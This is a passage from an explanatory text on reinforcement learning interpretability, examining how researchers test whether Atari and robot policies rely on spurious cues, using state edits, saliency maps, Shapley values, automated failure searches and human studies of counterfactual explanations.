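The drop in Pong could mean that the agents relied on the opponent, or that almost any unfamiliar change disrupts their play. Blüml and colleagues' other results show that the second explanation is a serious possibility. The table gives the average over the middle half of the games, before and after each change.

| Change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the agent's boxer becomes red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
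| River Raid: different colours | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 |
| Freeway: all cars become black | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Pong: the opponent stops following the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |

Changing colours alone ruined both agents' play in Boxing and River Raid. This may be partly a visibility problem, because PPO's training software converted the screen to greyscale. A red boxer could therefore become hard to distinguish from the background, much as the shrunken lines vanished in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes. Whatever the cause, an agent's collapse after the opponent's paddle disappears is not enough to show that it was following the paddle.

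The lazy opponent is better evidence because every object keeps its usual colour and shape. IMPALA's results also suggest that general fragility and reliance on the opponent are separate problems. IMPALA was as sensitive to colour as PPO in Boxing and River Raid, but its drop in Pong was small enough to be due to chance. If the lazy opponent merely exposed a general weakness, IMPALA should have collapsed in Pong as well. This comparison is only suggestive because it uses different games and the researchers had to run IMPALA with different software.

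The SCoBots provide more direct evidence, since a person can see in the tree that the decision depends on the opponent. Agents that receive a list of objects are also largely unaffected by changes of colour. The evidence is weaker for deep agents because it consists mainly of falling scores. These agents had almost never seen the ball approach while the opponent's paddle was elsewhere, so they may have failed because that combination was unfamiliar.

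Recording the agent's paddle position would help settle whether it follows the ball or the opponent's paddle. The tests proposed below assume that the agent usually lines its paddle up with whatever it follows.

| Test | Agent follows the opponent | Agent follows the ball | Any change upsets the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the colour of the score display | No effect | No effect | Score falls |
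| Stop the opponent while the ball approaches | Paddle waits level with the opponent | Paddle meets the ball | No consistent position |
| Draw the opponent 10 pixels too high while it plays as usual | Paddle moves up about 10 pixels | Paddle stays level with the ball | No consistent shift |

Drawing the opponent's paddle in the wrong place has the advantage of measuring how much the agent relies on it. If a shift of 10 pixels moves the agent's paddle by 9, the agent relies almost entirely on the opponent's paddle. If it moves the agent's paddle by 3, the agent probably uses both the ball and the opponent's paddle. Small shifts would also keep the screen close to what the agent saw in training, making the test less likely to measure only its reaction to strange images.

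### What a preference-trained version would need

In clips from ordinary games, a paddle that is level with the ball is nearly always level with the opponent's paddle too. A reward model fitted to people's choices between such clips could therefore learn to reward alignment with the opponent's paddle, even if people judged every clip by alignment with the ball.

Pairs of clips from games with the lazy opponent would show whether the reward model relies on the ball or the opponent's paddle. In one clip, the agent's paddle would move towards the ball's path, and in the other it would wait level with the opponent's paddle. Both clips should end before the ball arrives, because otherwise the reward model could choose correctly just by detecting a miss.

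The policies would need their own test with the lazy opponent, and so would a control group trained on the game's score under the same conditions. If both groups followed the opponent equally often, preference training would not be the cause. To remove the cue completely, the designer would have to delete the opponent from the inputs of both the reward model and the policy.

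## The tunnel in Breakout: checking attribution maps against edited game states

A SCoBot's decision tree shows that it uses the opponent's paddle in Pong. Most policies are neural networks that nobody can read this way, so researchers often rely on attribution maps instead. One of the best-known examples comes from Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Clearing a column of bricks opens a tunnel, and the ball can then bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, quickly hitting many bricks. Attribution maps of trained agents often highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues tested this interpretation by moving the tunnel.

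The agents in this section learned from the game's score or by copying an expert, not from preferences. Attribution maps would work the same way for a preference-trained policy or a reward model, and the same objections would apply.

### Three ways to compute a map

A *gradient map*, also called a Jacobian map, shows how quickly an output of the network changes when each pixel's brightness changes slightly. Tien and colleagues used the same calculation on their reward models. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied it to a network with two kinds of output. V(s) estimates the future reward from screen s, and the advantage A(s, a) estimates how much better action a is than the alternatives. If a* is the action with the highest advantage, the two maps are

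|∂V(s)/∂s| and |∂A(s, a*)/∂s|

In Enduro, a racing game, the first map highlighted the score and the horizon, where new cars appear. The second highlighted cars that were about to collide with the player.

A *perturbation map* blurs one small region at a time and measures how much the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, replace the screen I with

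I′ = I × (1 − M) + blur(I) × M

where the mask M is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and falls towards 0 further away. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the picture is blurred only near that point. The saliency of the point is

S = ½ Σₐ [u(a; I) − u(a; I′)]²

where u(a; I) is the network's raw score for action a, before it converts the scores to probabilities. They repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies of an 80 × 80 screen. A second map uses the critic's value estimate in place of the action scores.

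An *object map* removes whole objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, find each object by sliding a small picture of it across the screen until it matches. They then paint over the object in the background colour and calculate

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

where Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of future reward after taking action a. A positive w means that the estimate falls when the object disappears, as it might for a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man. A ghost would usually have a negative w.

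A large value on these maps does not always mean that the object affects the agent's choice. Suppose that removing a ghost raises Q from 10 to 12 for every action. The ghost gets a w of −2, but the best action stays the same. *Dueling Network Architectures* reports that in Seaquest, a submarine game, the average value of a state was about 15, while the best action was only about 0.04 better than the second best. An object could therefore change every Q by 1, which is 25 times that gap, without changing the choice. The perturbation formula has a similar problem. If a blur raises the raw scores of all four actions by 1, S is 2, but the action probabilities do not change.

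### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for claims about an agent's behaviour that used a saliency map as evidence. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers, all about Atari games. All 46 described the agent as focusing on the highlighted areas, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence, and none of the 21 based on gradient maps did.

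In the three experiments, researchers observed what the agents did. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps suggested that the agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside its usual route. The agent ignored it. In Space Invaders, an agent that always shot from the left failed when they inverted the triangle of enemy ships. In Seaquest, they suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, so they watched it play and found that it usually suffocated.

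An untested claim may still be true, but some of the 46 would be hard to test at all. One paper described a Seaquest agent as misunderstanding a diver to be an enemy, and another described an Enduro agent as celebrating in advance. To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

*{objects or concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}*

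The claim about Breakout is that the bricks are salient, and that the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. A tester can change the bricks and check whether the attribution map and the agent's behaviour change as the claim predicts.

One of the untested claims is about Pong. Greydanus and colleagues found that as the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploited the predictable opponent. But their agent has a memory, and the formula blurs only the current frame, so the agent could still have known where the ball was from earlier frames. A dark area on the map is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores what is there. Holding the opponent's paddle still, as HackAtari does,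 would better test whether the agent depends on the opponent's usual movements.

### Moving the tunnel

To move the bricks, a tester needs access to the game's state. *ToyBox* (2018) explains that the usual Atari emulator provides a screen image or 1,024 bits of memory, but no list of bricks. Toybox rewrites the games from scratch so that a program can pause a game, export its state, delete a brick or move the ball, and resume. In *Toybox* (2019), Tosch, Clary and colleagues describe versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. They trained 30 agents on each game, using ten seeds for each of three algorithms. In Breakout and Amidar, the agents scored about as well as agents trained on the originals.

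Atrey and colleagues trained a Breakout agent with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and chose a frame in which the tunnel was strongly highlighted. They then shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, which moved the tunnel but kept its shape. They expected the highlighting to follow the tunnel if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general. Instead, the highlighting weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right.

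The paddle was on the right in that frame, so the tunnel's position relative to the paddle might have explained the difference. The researchers therefore moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, and tried mirroring the scene. The highlighting still didn't match the original. They conclude that the highlighting depended heavily on location, so it was not a response to tunnels as such.

Shifting only the bricks gives weaker evidence than mirroring the whole scene. Moving the tunnel without the ball changes how easily the ball can reach it, so even an agent that aims at tunnels might respond differently. If the whole scene is mirrored, an agent that aimed equally well at any tunnel would have as much reason to aim at this one as it had in the original scene.

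However, the researchers measured only the maps in this case, not where the agent hit the ball. A map can change a lot while the action barely changes, and the reverse is also possible. In an invented example, an agent chooses between left and right, and the raw score for right is always 0. The score for left, and the resulting probability of going left, change as follows when the tester blurs the gap:

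| Scene | Score for left | Probability of left | Saliency of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 → 3 | 0.998 → 0.953 | 4.5 |
| Mirrored | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.622 → 0.378 | 0.5 |

The gap is nine times as salient in the original scene as in the mirrored one, but blurring it in the original hardly affects the agent's choice. In the mirrored scene, the same blur changes which action is more likely. So a highlight that fades after an edit isn't enough to show that the agent has stopped responding to the gap.

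It is also somewhat unclear which part of the network the tunnel claim describes. Greydanus and colleagues reported that their Breakout agent entered a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, after which the critic's map highlighted the far left of the wall for about 70 frames. As in CoinRun, the critic and the actor can respond to different things, so the critic could well predict more points near a tunnel even if the actor never aimed at it.

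Tosch and colleagues tested the behaviour in a different agent, trained with PPO. For each brick, they removed all the other bricks in its column, leaving a tunnel blocked only by that brick, and measured how long the agent took to hit it. They expected some symmetry between the two sides of the wall if the agent could aim at a nearly finished tunnel.

The agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly. It took somewhat longer to hit bricks in the column to the left and some in the upper left, and the times for nearly all the other bricks were about equal. In the games the researchers watched, it sent the ball to predictable places however the bricks were arranged. The same agent had coped with most starting angles of the ball, including some it may never have met in training, so it had not simply lost its ability to play.

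This is better evidence against aiming than the maps, but it comes from a single trained agent, and the time to hit a brick also depends on where the ball bounces. A more direct test would be to start many games from the same position, changing only whether the gap is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and record where the ball next meets the wall. If the agent aims at the gap, the landing point will move with it.

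### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In the maze game Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The score doesn't affect where the player should go next, but in a predictable game it rises in much the same way each time. An agent could therefore use the score, a spurious correlate of its progress through the maze, to keep track of its place in a memorised route.

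Atrey and colleagues edited the displayed score in four ways and recorded the agent's reward and the score's saliency over 1,000 steps, with 50 samples. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, both measured relative to the original game.

| Edit to the displayed score | Object map | Perturbation map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
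| Changed to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one number for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000 and reduced at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Reward over time changed under all four edits, usually because the agent died early. The researchers note in particular that the edits that made the score jump around were damaging. Yet the saliency of the score over time stayed close to what it was in the original game. Similar maps could therefore accompany both good play and early death. Even the strongest correlation in the table accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

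The paper's text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but its results give p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This discrepancy matters little, because successive steps in a game are not independent, so these p-values probably overstate the evidence. The researchers also set the saliency to zero after an agent died, which could itself create some correlation.

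This is the only one of the paper's three case studies that measured behaviour. Changing the displayed score doesn't move the enemies or alter the maze, so the worse results must have come from changes in the agent's actions. The map correctly suggested that the score mattered, but it couldn't show how the agent used the score or how much an edit would hurt performance.

The measured rewards don't clearly show that the agent used the score to follow a memorised route. Witty and colleagues found that a tiny edit to the maze could ruin an Amidar agent's play, so unfamiliar numbers on the screen might do the same. Showing the correct score in a different colour would help distinguish between the two explanations. An agent that reads the number should be less affected by the new colour than by a wrong number.

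In the third case study, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which would make sense for an agent that had learned to avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then edited the state to move enemies closer and further away. With object maps, saliency had almost no correlation with the edited distances, ranging from −0.063 to 0.039 across the five enemies.

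In the perturbation maps from ordinary play, each of the five enemies was slightly more salient when it was closer to the player, with correlations between distance and saliency ranging from −0.19 to −0.32. After the edits, only one enemy had a correlation with a p-value below 0.05, and it was weak, at −0.126. Something else that changes during a game, such as the player's location, may have produced the relationship in ordinary play. But most of the enemies had far fewer edited frames than the first one, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

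These experiments measured only saliency, so they don't show whether the agent avoided enemies. Tosch and colleagues tested that with an agent also trained with A2C. In the original game, the enemies appear to follow fixed loops stored in a table, so if a tester moves an enemy, it jumps straight back to its place in the loop. The team therefore replaced the loops with rules that made the enemies move randomly or chase the player.

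When Tosch and colleagues started the enemies close to the player, the agent did surprisingly well at first because it used up its jumps to pass over them. Without jumps, it died quickly unless the enemies followed their usual loops. They conclude that the agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies and may have memorised their paths instead. An agent that had memorised the paths would have little reason to respond more strongly to a nearby enemy, which is consistent with the object maps. Researchers could not detect this memorisation from the agent's success in the ordinary game, because the loops never change there.

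### Benchmarks for maps

Researchers can also check a map against a cue they planted. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert's moves in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. For some agents, pixels at the top of the screen indicated the expert's most likely move, while control agents saw random pixels there. Both groups played at least as well as people, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The maps for the first group highlighted the hint pixels and differed clearly from the control group's maps in all three games.

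This is good evidence that a map can detect strong reliance on a small, separate cue. Showing the trained agents false hints would have confirmed the reliance directly. The hint pixels were also easier to interpret than a tunnel because they had a fixed place and one meaning.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on agents for four games. The first test replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that explains what the network learned should change drastically. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed relatively little when the output layer became random, although that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Their method adds up changes in the scores for all actions, and the problem largely disappeared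 when Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action.

Their second test starts with a completely hidden screen and uncovers the pixels that the map ranks highest, about 1.2% at a time. If the ranking is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. The table gives the average recovery over 1,000 states of Ms. Pac-Man (higher is better). Occlusion is a simple method that paints patches of the screen black, and SARFA is a later method that concentrates on the chosen action.

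| Output measured, and how the test hides pixels | Occlusion | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues' blur | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Value, random colours | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, random colours | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.03 | −0.22 |

With black pixels, occlusion was best for the value and SARFA was best for the advantage. With random colours, both did worse than a map that ranked the pixels at random. This seems to be because a map mostly measures sensitivity to the distortion that produced it. Occlusion with grey patches did much better on random colours, but only about as well as a random map on black.

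None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the in-game score, while the other methods' maps regularly did. The score shows how well a game is going, so it bears more on the value of the current state than on the choice between actions. A map that highlights the score is therefore weak evidence that the agent uses it to choose actions, although in Amidar the edits showed that the score did affect the agent's play.

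Atrey and colleagues' objection to distorted images also applies to this benchmark, so a method can score well on it but poorly predict what happens when an object actually moves in the game. Ranking the methods by how well they predict the effects of state edits would be more useful for testing reliance.

### Shapley values for policies

Shapley values divide credit by revealing features in every possible order, as in the road-sign example. The same calculation can run over groups of features. If C is a set of features already visible and v(C) is the policy's output with only those features, the credit for feature i among n features is

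φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

The sum covers every set C that doesn't contain i. The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where it comes second, and 1/3 when it comes last.

The amount of computation grows quickly, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty features require about a million values of v for a single state, and each value may be an average over many ways of filling in the hidden features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, a faster method that estimates the credits and can adapt as the policy changes during training. Other recent work, including *ReShap* (2026), applies Shapley values to policies with many inputs and several actions.

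A faster calculation still depends on how the method fills in the hidden features. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) fills them in using their correlations. As the box example showed, this can give credit to a feature that the policy ignores, which makes it a poor way to find spurious correlates. In Pong, it would divide the credit between the ball and the opponent's paddle, regardless of which one the agent followed.

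The output being explained also has to match the question. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* argues that credits for a value function are unrelated to the agent's behaviour or performance. Beechey and colleagues therefore explain an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately in their later framework. In Breakout, the gap could get a lot of credit for the critic's prediction and none for which way the paddle moves.

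### Maps combined with behavioural tests

Saliency maps are still widely used, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that add written explanations to them. A written explanation makes a map easier to follow, but it needs testing as much as the map does.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to Atrey and colleagues by continuing to use attribution maps and building tests around them. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average the totals over 50 screens, and track the averages throughout training. Because the screens stay the same, any change in the averages comes from the network. Their main attribution method passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons that contributed. They repeat key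 results with gradient and perturbation maps.

Beylier and colleagues accept that these totals can't establish whether the policy uses a feature, so they also measure behaviour. In Breakout, they compare agents trained with four algorithms and change the colour of the bricks. They also change the score display and the wall above it, a comparison that the Amidar study lacked. They report that differences in the maps correspond to measurable differences in behaviour across their case studies, which also include a custom version of Pong and a simulated human body. In the simulated body, they find agents that rely too much on redundant senses.

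A correspondence across agents between their attribution maps and their performance with new colours is still weaker evidence than an edit to one agent's input, because algorithms that produce different maps may also differ in other ways that affect this performance.

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use interventions instead of attribution maps. They add random changes to a policy's actions, record the effect on total reward, and fit a simpler causal model to the results. In tasks that included robot table tennis, this revealed biases and failures in trained policies. Because the method changes actions instead of features, it can show that hitting the ball slightly later would earn more reward, but not what the policy relied on to choose the timing.

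## Searching for wrong reliance automatically, and whether people can see it

Every test so far began with a suspected feature, such as a colour, a coin's usual position or the opponent's paddle, but designers often don't know which feature to suspect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that policies which turn camera images and written instructions into movements remain sensitive to spurious features of their surroundings, and that designers may be unable to anticipate the resulting failures. A program can try many changes and report those that cause failures. Designers can also show people how the policy behaves in unusual situations and see whether they spot the fault.

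None of the policies in this section learned from preferences. The grid-world and Atari agents learned from a given reward, and most of the robots learned from demonstrations.

### Editing one feature at a time

ReCCoVER, the algorithm Gajcin and Dusparic developed, takes a trained policy, its estimates of future reward and a list of features. It has five steps:

1. Pick critical states. A state s is critical if its estimate V(s) is higher than V(s′) for every state s′ that the agent can reach from it with one action. These are usually moments just before a large reward.
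2. In each critical state, set one feature to another value and leave the rest alone. Repeat for every feature and value.
3. Keep the edits that lead to novel states. A state that appears n times in recordings of the policy has a novelty of 1/√n, and a state that never appears has a novelty of 1.
4. Run the policy from each remaining state for a few steps. Do the same with comparison policies that each see only some of the features.
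5. If a comparison policy earns much more than the original, report the state, the edit and the features that the better policy used.

The experiments kept only states with a novelty above 0.9. A state that appears twice in the recordings scores 0.71, so the remaining states appear once or not at all.

Editing one feature at a time gives N × M environments for each critical state, where N is the number of features and M is the number of values each can take. Five features with five values each give 25 environments, compared with 250 for changing two features at once and 3,125 for changing all five. Editing one at a time is much less work, but it misses failures that require two changes together. The comparison policies are a bigger obstacle, because each of the 2ᴺ subsets of features needs one. Gajcin and Dusparic train a single network for all the subsets, hiding a random set of features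 in each training episode and indicating to the network which ones are visible.

They tested the algorithm on two small tasks, using policies they had deliberately trained to rely on the wrong feature. In the first, a taxi picks up a passenger in a 5 × 5 grid and drives to one of four destinations. They added a description of the passenger that usually predicts the destination, then randomised the destination feature in training so that the policy had to rely on the description. In the second, the agent waits behind another car at a traffic light. They randomised the light's colour in training, and the policy learned to follow the car.

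| | Taxi | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Critical states | 16 | 2 |
| Edited environments per critical state, average | 8.81 | 14 |
| Steps run in each environment | 3 | 1 |
| Critical states with harmful reliance, confused policy | 4 | 1 |
| Critical states with harmful reliance, retrained policy | 0 | 0 |

In each of the four taxi states, the taxi is at one of the four destinations with the passenger on board. When ReCCoVER changed the destination in these states, the confused policy did badly, and a policy that couldn't see the description did well. ReCCoVER reported nothing at the pick-up points, because the destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi. In the traffic task, it found the case where the confused policy ran a red light because the car ahead drove on.

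To retrain the policies, the researchers randomised the misleading feature only in the part of the task where it had done harm. At a red light, for example, the new policy had to ignore the movement of the car ahead, but elsewhere it still needed that information to avoid a collision. The researchers also let the car ahead run red lights during this training, so practice with conflicting cues may account for some of the improvement.

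These results show that the algorithm can detect complete reliance on a planted cue. They are weaker evidence that it can find a cue nobody suspects. Of the 32 possible feature sets in the taxi task, the researchers used four, which differed only in whether they included the destination and the description, so they had in effect already chosen which two features to compare. A person also had to examine the reported environments and decide which features the policy should ignore in each.

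ReCCoVER needs named features that a program can set independently, which a camera image doesn't provide. It also needs a trustworthy score. If the tester compares policies using a reward model that favours colour over size, fetching the small red box will count as a success, and the search won't report a problem.

### Searching for conditions that make robots fail

Recent methods for robots search larger spaces. *ROBOGATE* (2026) varies eight conditions in a pick-and-place task, including friction, mass, size, shape and the number of obstacles. Five values for each would give 390,625 combinations, so the method concentrates its trials near the boundary between success and failure. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail at tasks such as grasping, inserting parts and opening drawers.

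These methods look for failures, but a failure may come from a weak grip rather than a spurious correlate. They can also miss reliance on the wrong feature. For example, *ROBOGATE* sorts failures into missed grasps, lost grips, collisions and timeouts, so a robot that smoothly delivers the wrong box fits none of its categories.

Trials on physical robots are slow, so *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict failures without running trials. The tester first chooses conditions, such as a different background or a person standing nearby. For each condition, an image generator makes four edited versions of each ordinary camera image, and a second model picks the best one or rejects them all.

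The method then measures how much each edited image differs from ordinary images inside the policy's network. It runs the image through the network, records the internal activations, and finds their distance to the closest activations from ordinary images. The tester sets a distance threshold so that the share of ordinary images beyond it equals the policy's known failure rate. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time, 35% of ordinary images should fall beyond the threshold. If 90% of images with a raised table fall beyond it, the predicted success rate with a raised table is 10%.

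Those two rates match a real result, in which raising the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. Few designers would have guessed which change mattered. The policy had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects and positions. Over twelve conditions and more than 500 physical trials, the predicted and actual success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for another.

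Unfamiliarity could be the wrong signal for detecting wrong reliance, though. Suppose a robot chooses boxes by colour and its network no longer represents size. A small red box will then look much the same inside the network as the large red boxes from training. The method would rate the scene as familiar and predict success, but the robot would fetch the wrong box. The more completely a policy ignores the intended feature, the less unusual its internal activity will be on a conflict test.

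Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, also note that unfamiliar conditions don't always cause failure and that familiar ones sometimes do, so they train on recorded successes and failures instead. One network learns to place conditions with similar outcomes close together on a kind of map. A second policy then moves around the map and earns reward for reaching points whose nearest recorded run was a failure. The robot doesn't have to move during this search.

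Given one condition in which the robot succeeded and one in which it failed, this method ranked them correctly 80.7% of the time on average over three tasks. The best general-purpose vision-language model scored 54.3%, and guessing would give 50%. On 21 conditions absent from the method's training, its accuracy was between 61% and 80% in four simulated tasks.

The researchers chose the first set of recorded conditions from their knowledge of what tends to go wrong. The method can extend a suspicion about red tables to black ones, but it probably can't find a kind of failure unlike any in the recordings. It also identifies a condition but not the feature behind it. When the table was raised, the robot may have been lowering its gripper to a memorised height, or the new view may have disrupted it more generally. Lowering the table would help separate these explanations, because a gripper moving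 to a memorised height would close in the air above the objects.

### Showing people the policy in new places

A person watching a policy might notice a pattern that isn't on any list of test conditions. Ordinary recordings don't help much with this because they show only situations in which the policy does well. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, therefore interrupt the policy at a random moment, let a second policy steer the agent to a different state, and then return control to the original policy so that viewers can see what it does from there. The agent reaches the new state through its own actions, so the method avoids the objection that the test states are impossible.

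They tested this with people recruited online and an agent in a grid of four rooms. The agent had been trained starting from one room and usually failed when it started in another. Each participant watched ten videos of one kind: random recordings from training, moments when the policy was most certain of its action, or videos from the new method. Participants then saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and chose which of three continuations was its own.

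| Videos shown | Chose the right continuation | Judged success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random recordings | 4% | 63.15% |
| Moments of high certainty | 14.58% | 64.11% |
| Behaviour from new places | 36.38% | 69.04% |

Guessing would give 33.3% in the first task. With ten participants per group answering ten questions each, the 95% interval for 36.38% runs from about 28% to 46% even if all the answers were independent. People may therefore have learned nothing from the videos of new places.

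The other two groups did far worse than guessing, which may be the more useful result. One of the false continuations always showed the agent succeeding, and Frost and colleagues had the impression that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Watching good behaviour in training seems to have made people confident in the wrong answer.

In the second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given starting point. The three groups did not differ significantly. Each agent in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right about 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

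The setting was also unusually favourable to the method. The researchers wrote the steering policy by hand so that it could reach every part of the grid, which would be difficult in a larger environment.

### Pictures of what would have changed the action

Another kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, shows the smallest change to a situation that would have made the agent act differently, such as moving right instead of left. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, generate these explanations as images of Atari games. Their program takes the agent's internal representation of a screen, adjusts it until the agent's preferred action changes, and draws a new screen to match.

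They tested the pictures on a flawed Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. In this game, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens. The researchers had tried other flaws, but these were too obvious. An agent that saw half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding. The agent that couldn't see its ship scored about as well as a normal one after longer training.

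Sixty people who weren't experts in machine learning played the game, watched videos of both agents and said which one was faulty. They then studied 20 screens, ten from each agent. Each screen appeared beside a similar one in which the agent would act differently, with the differences highlighted. For half the participants, the second screen was a generated variation of the first. The others saw a real screen, chosen from 25 million frames of recorded play because it was the closest match in the agent's internal representation.

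| | Generated pictures | Real screens |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flawed agent from the videos | 17 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Identified it after the explanations | 27 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Also named what it couldn't see | 18 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Guessing both the agent and the missing object would succeed 12.5% of the time, or about 4 times in 30. The generated pictures clearly helped, but the real screens did not. They may have made things worse, although the fall from 19 to 14 could be due to chance. Even 25 million frames often contained no close match, so the second screen might have many more aliens or come from a different stage of the game. In one example the ship had also moved, which suggested that the flawed agent was responding to it.

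People found the flaw because the ship never moved in the flawed agent's generated pictures. This kind of fault is easy to show because one object stays still while others change. Olson and colleagues also raised the setting that controls how much the pictures change when they generated the flawed agent's pictures, to make the changes easier to see. Some of the difference between the two sets of pictures may come from that setting.

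Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, later tested how often such pictures make an agent take the intended action. When they fed the pictures back to the same two Space Invaders agents, the agents took that action only 18% and 17% of the time, and choosing at random among the game's six actions would give 17%. The agents normally see four successive frames, but the test repeated one picture four times, which removes all motion and may have lowered the figures. Even so, participants had identified the flaw from pictures that often misrepresented what would change the agent's action.

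Huber and colleagues treat the task as translation between groups of images. They train a network to convert screens where the agent goes left into screens where it goes right, changing as little as possible. The normal Space Invaders agent took the intended action on 70% of the converted screens, and the flawed agent did so on 53%. The network also left the ship unchanged in the flawed agent's screens, but the researchers didn't test the converted screens on people in this game.

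Their human study used three Pac-Man agents. One was trained on the normal score, which gives the most points for eating ghosts that have turned blue. The second earned reward only for eating power pills, which turn the ghosts blue, and the third for staying alive. For each agent, participants saw five important moments and picked up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. On average, they got 0.80 of the three agents right without counterfactual pictures, 1.18 with pictures from Olson and colleagues' method, and 1.65 with pictures from the new method.

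This better understanding didn't help participants choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. They also weren't more satisfied with the explanations, and some complained about visual errors in the pictures.

The improvement from 0.80 to 1.65 is probably real but may be overstated. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people who saw the new pictures and none of those who saw no pictures. One ground for exclusion was never looking at the explanations, which could apply only to the groups that had them. Removing careless participants only from the groups with pictures would raise those groups' scores.

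They also scored participants' answers on the assumption that an agent rewarded for eating power pills relies mainly on power pills. If the agent had learned to ignore the pills, as CoinRun's agent mostly ignored coins, a participant who noticed this would have been marked wrong. Moving the pills and ghosts in the game's state and recording how the agents responded would have given a more reliable answer key.

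### When a picture changes two features

The real screens confused people because too much had changed. Generated pictures can also change too much, in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose a robot stands between a large red box on its left and a small blue one on its right, and goes left. In all the robot's training images, the large box was red. An image generator trained on those images has to produce a realistic scene in which the robot would go right. It will probably draw the large red box on the right, because none of those images showed a large blue one.

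| Boxes in the picture (left, right) | Robot that follows size | Robot that follows colour |
|---|---|---|
| Large red, small blue (original) | Left | Left |
| Small blue, large red (generated) | Right | Right |
| Large blue, small red (only colours swapped) | Left | Right |
| Small red, large blue (only sizes swapped) | Right | Left |

The generated picture passes Huber and colleagues' check because it changes the robot's choice, but it does this for both robots, so it can't tell them apart. A viewer who expects the robot to care about size will see that the larger box has moved and take this as confirmation. The instruction to change as little as possible helps with this problem, but the instruction to look realistic makes it worse, because the separate swaps never occurred in training. A tester can tell the robots apart by making each change alone.

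Generated pictures can also contain unintended changes. Olson and colleagues found that small objects such as bullets sometimes vanished, and one picture of Seaquest contained two submarines, although the game only ever has one. A missing bullet may mean that the agent responds to bullets, or only that the generator failed to draw it. The ball in Pong could vanish in the same way.

### What search and people each miss

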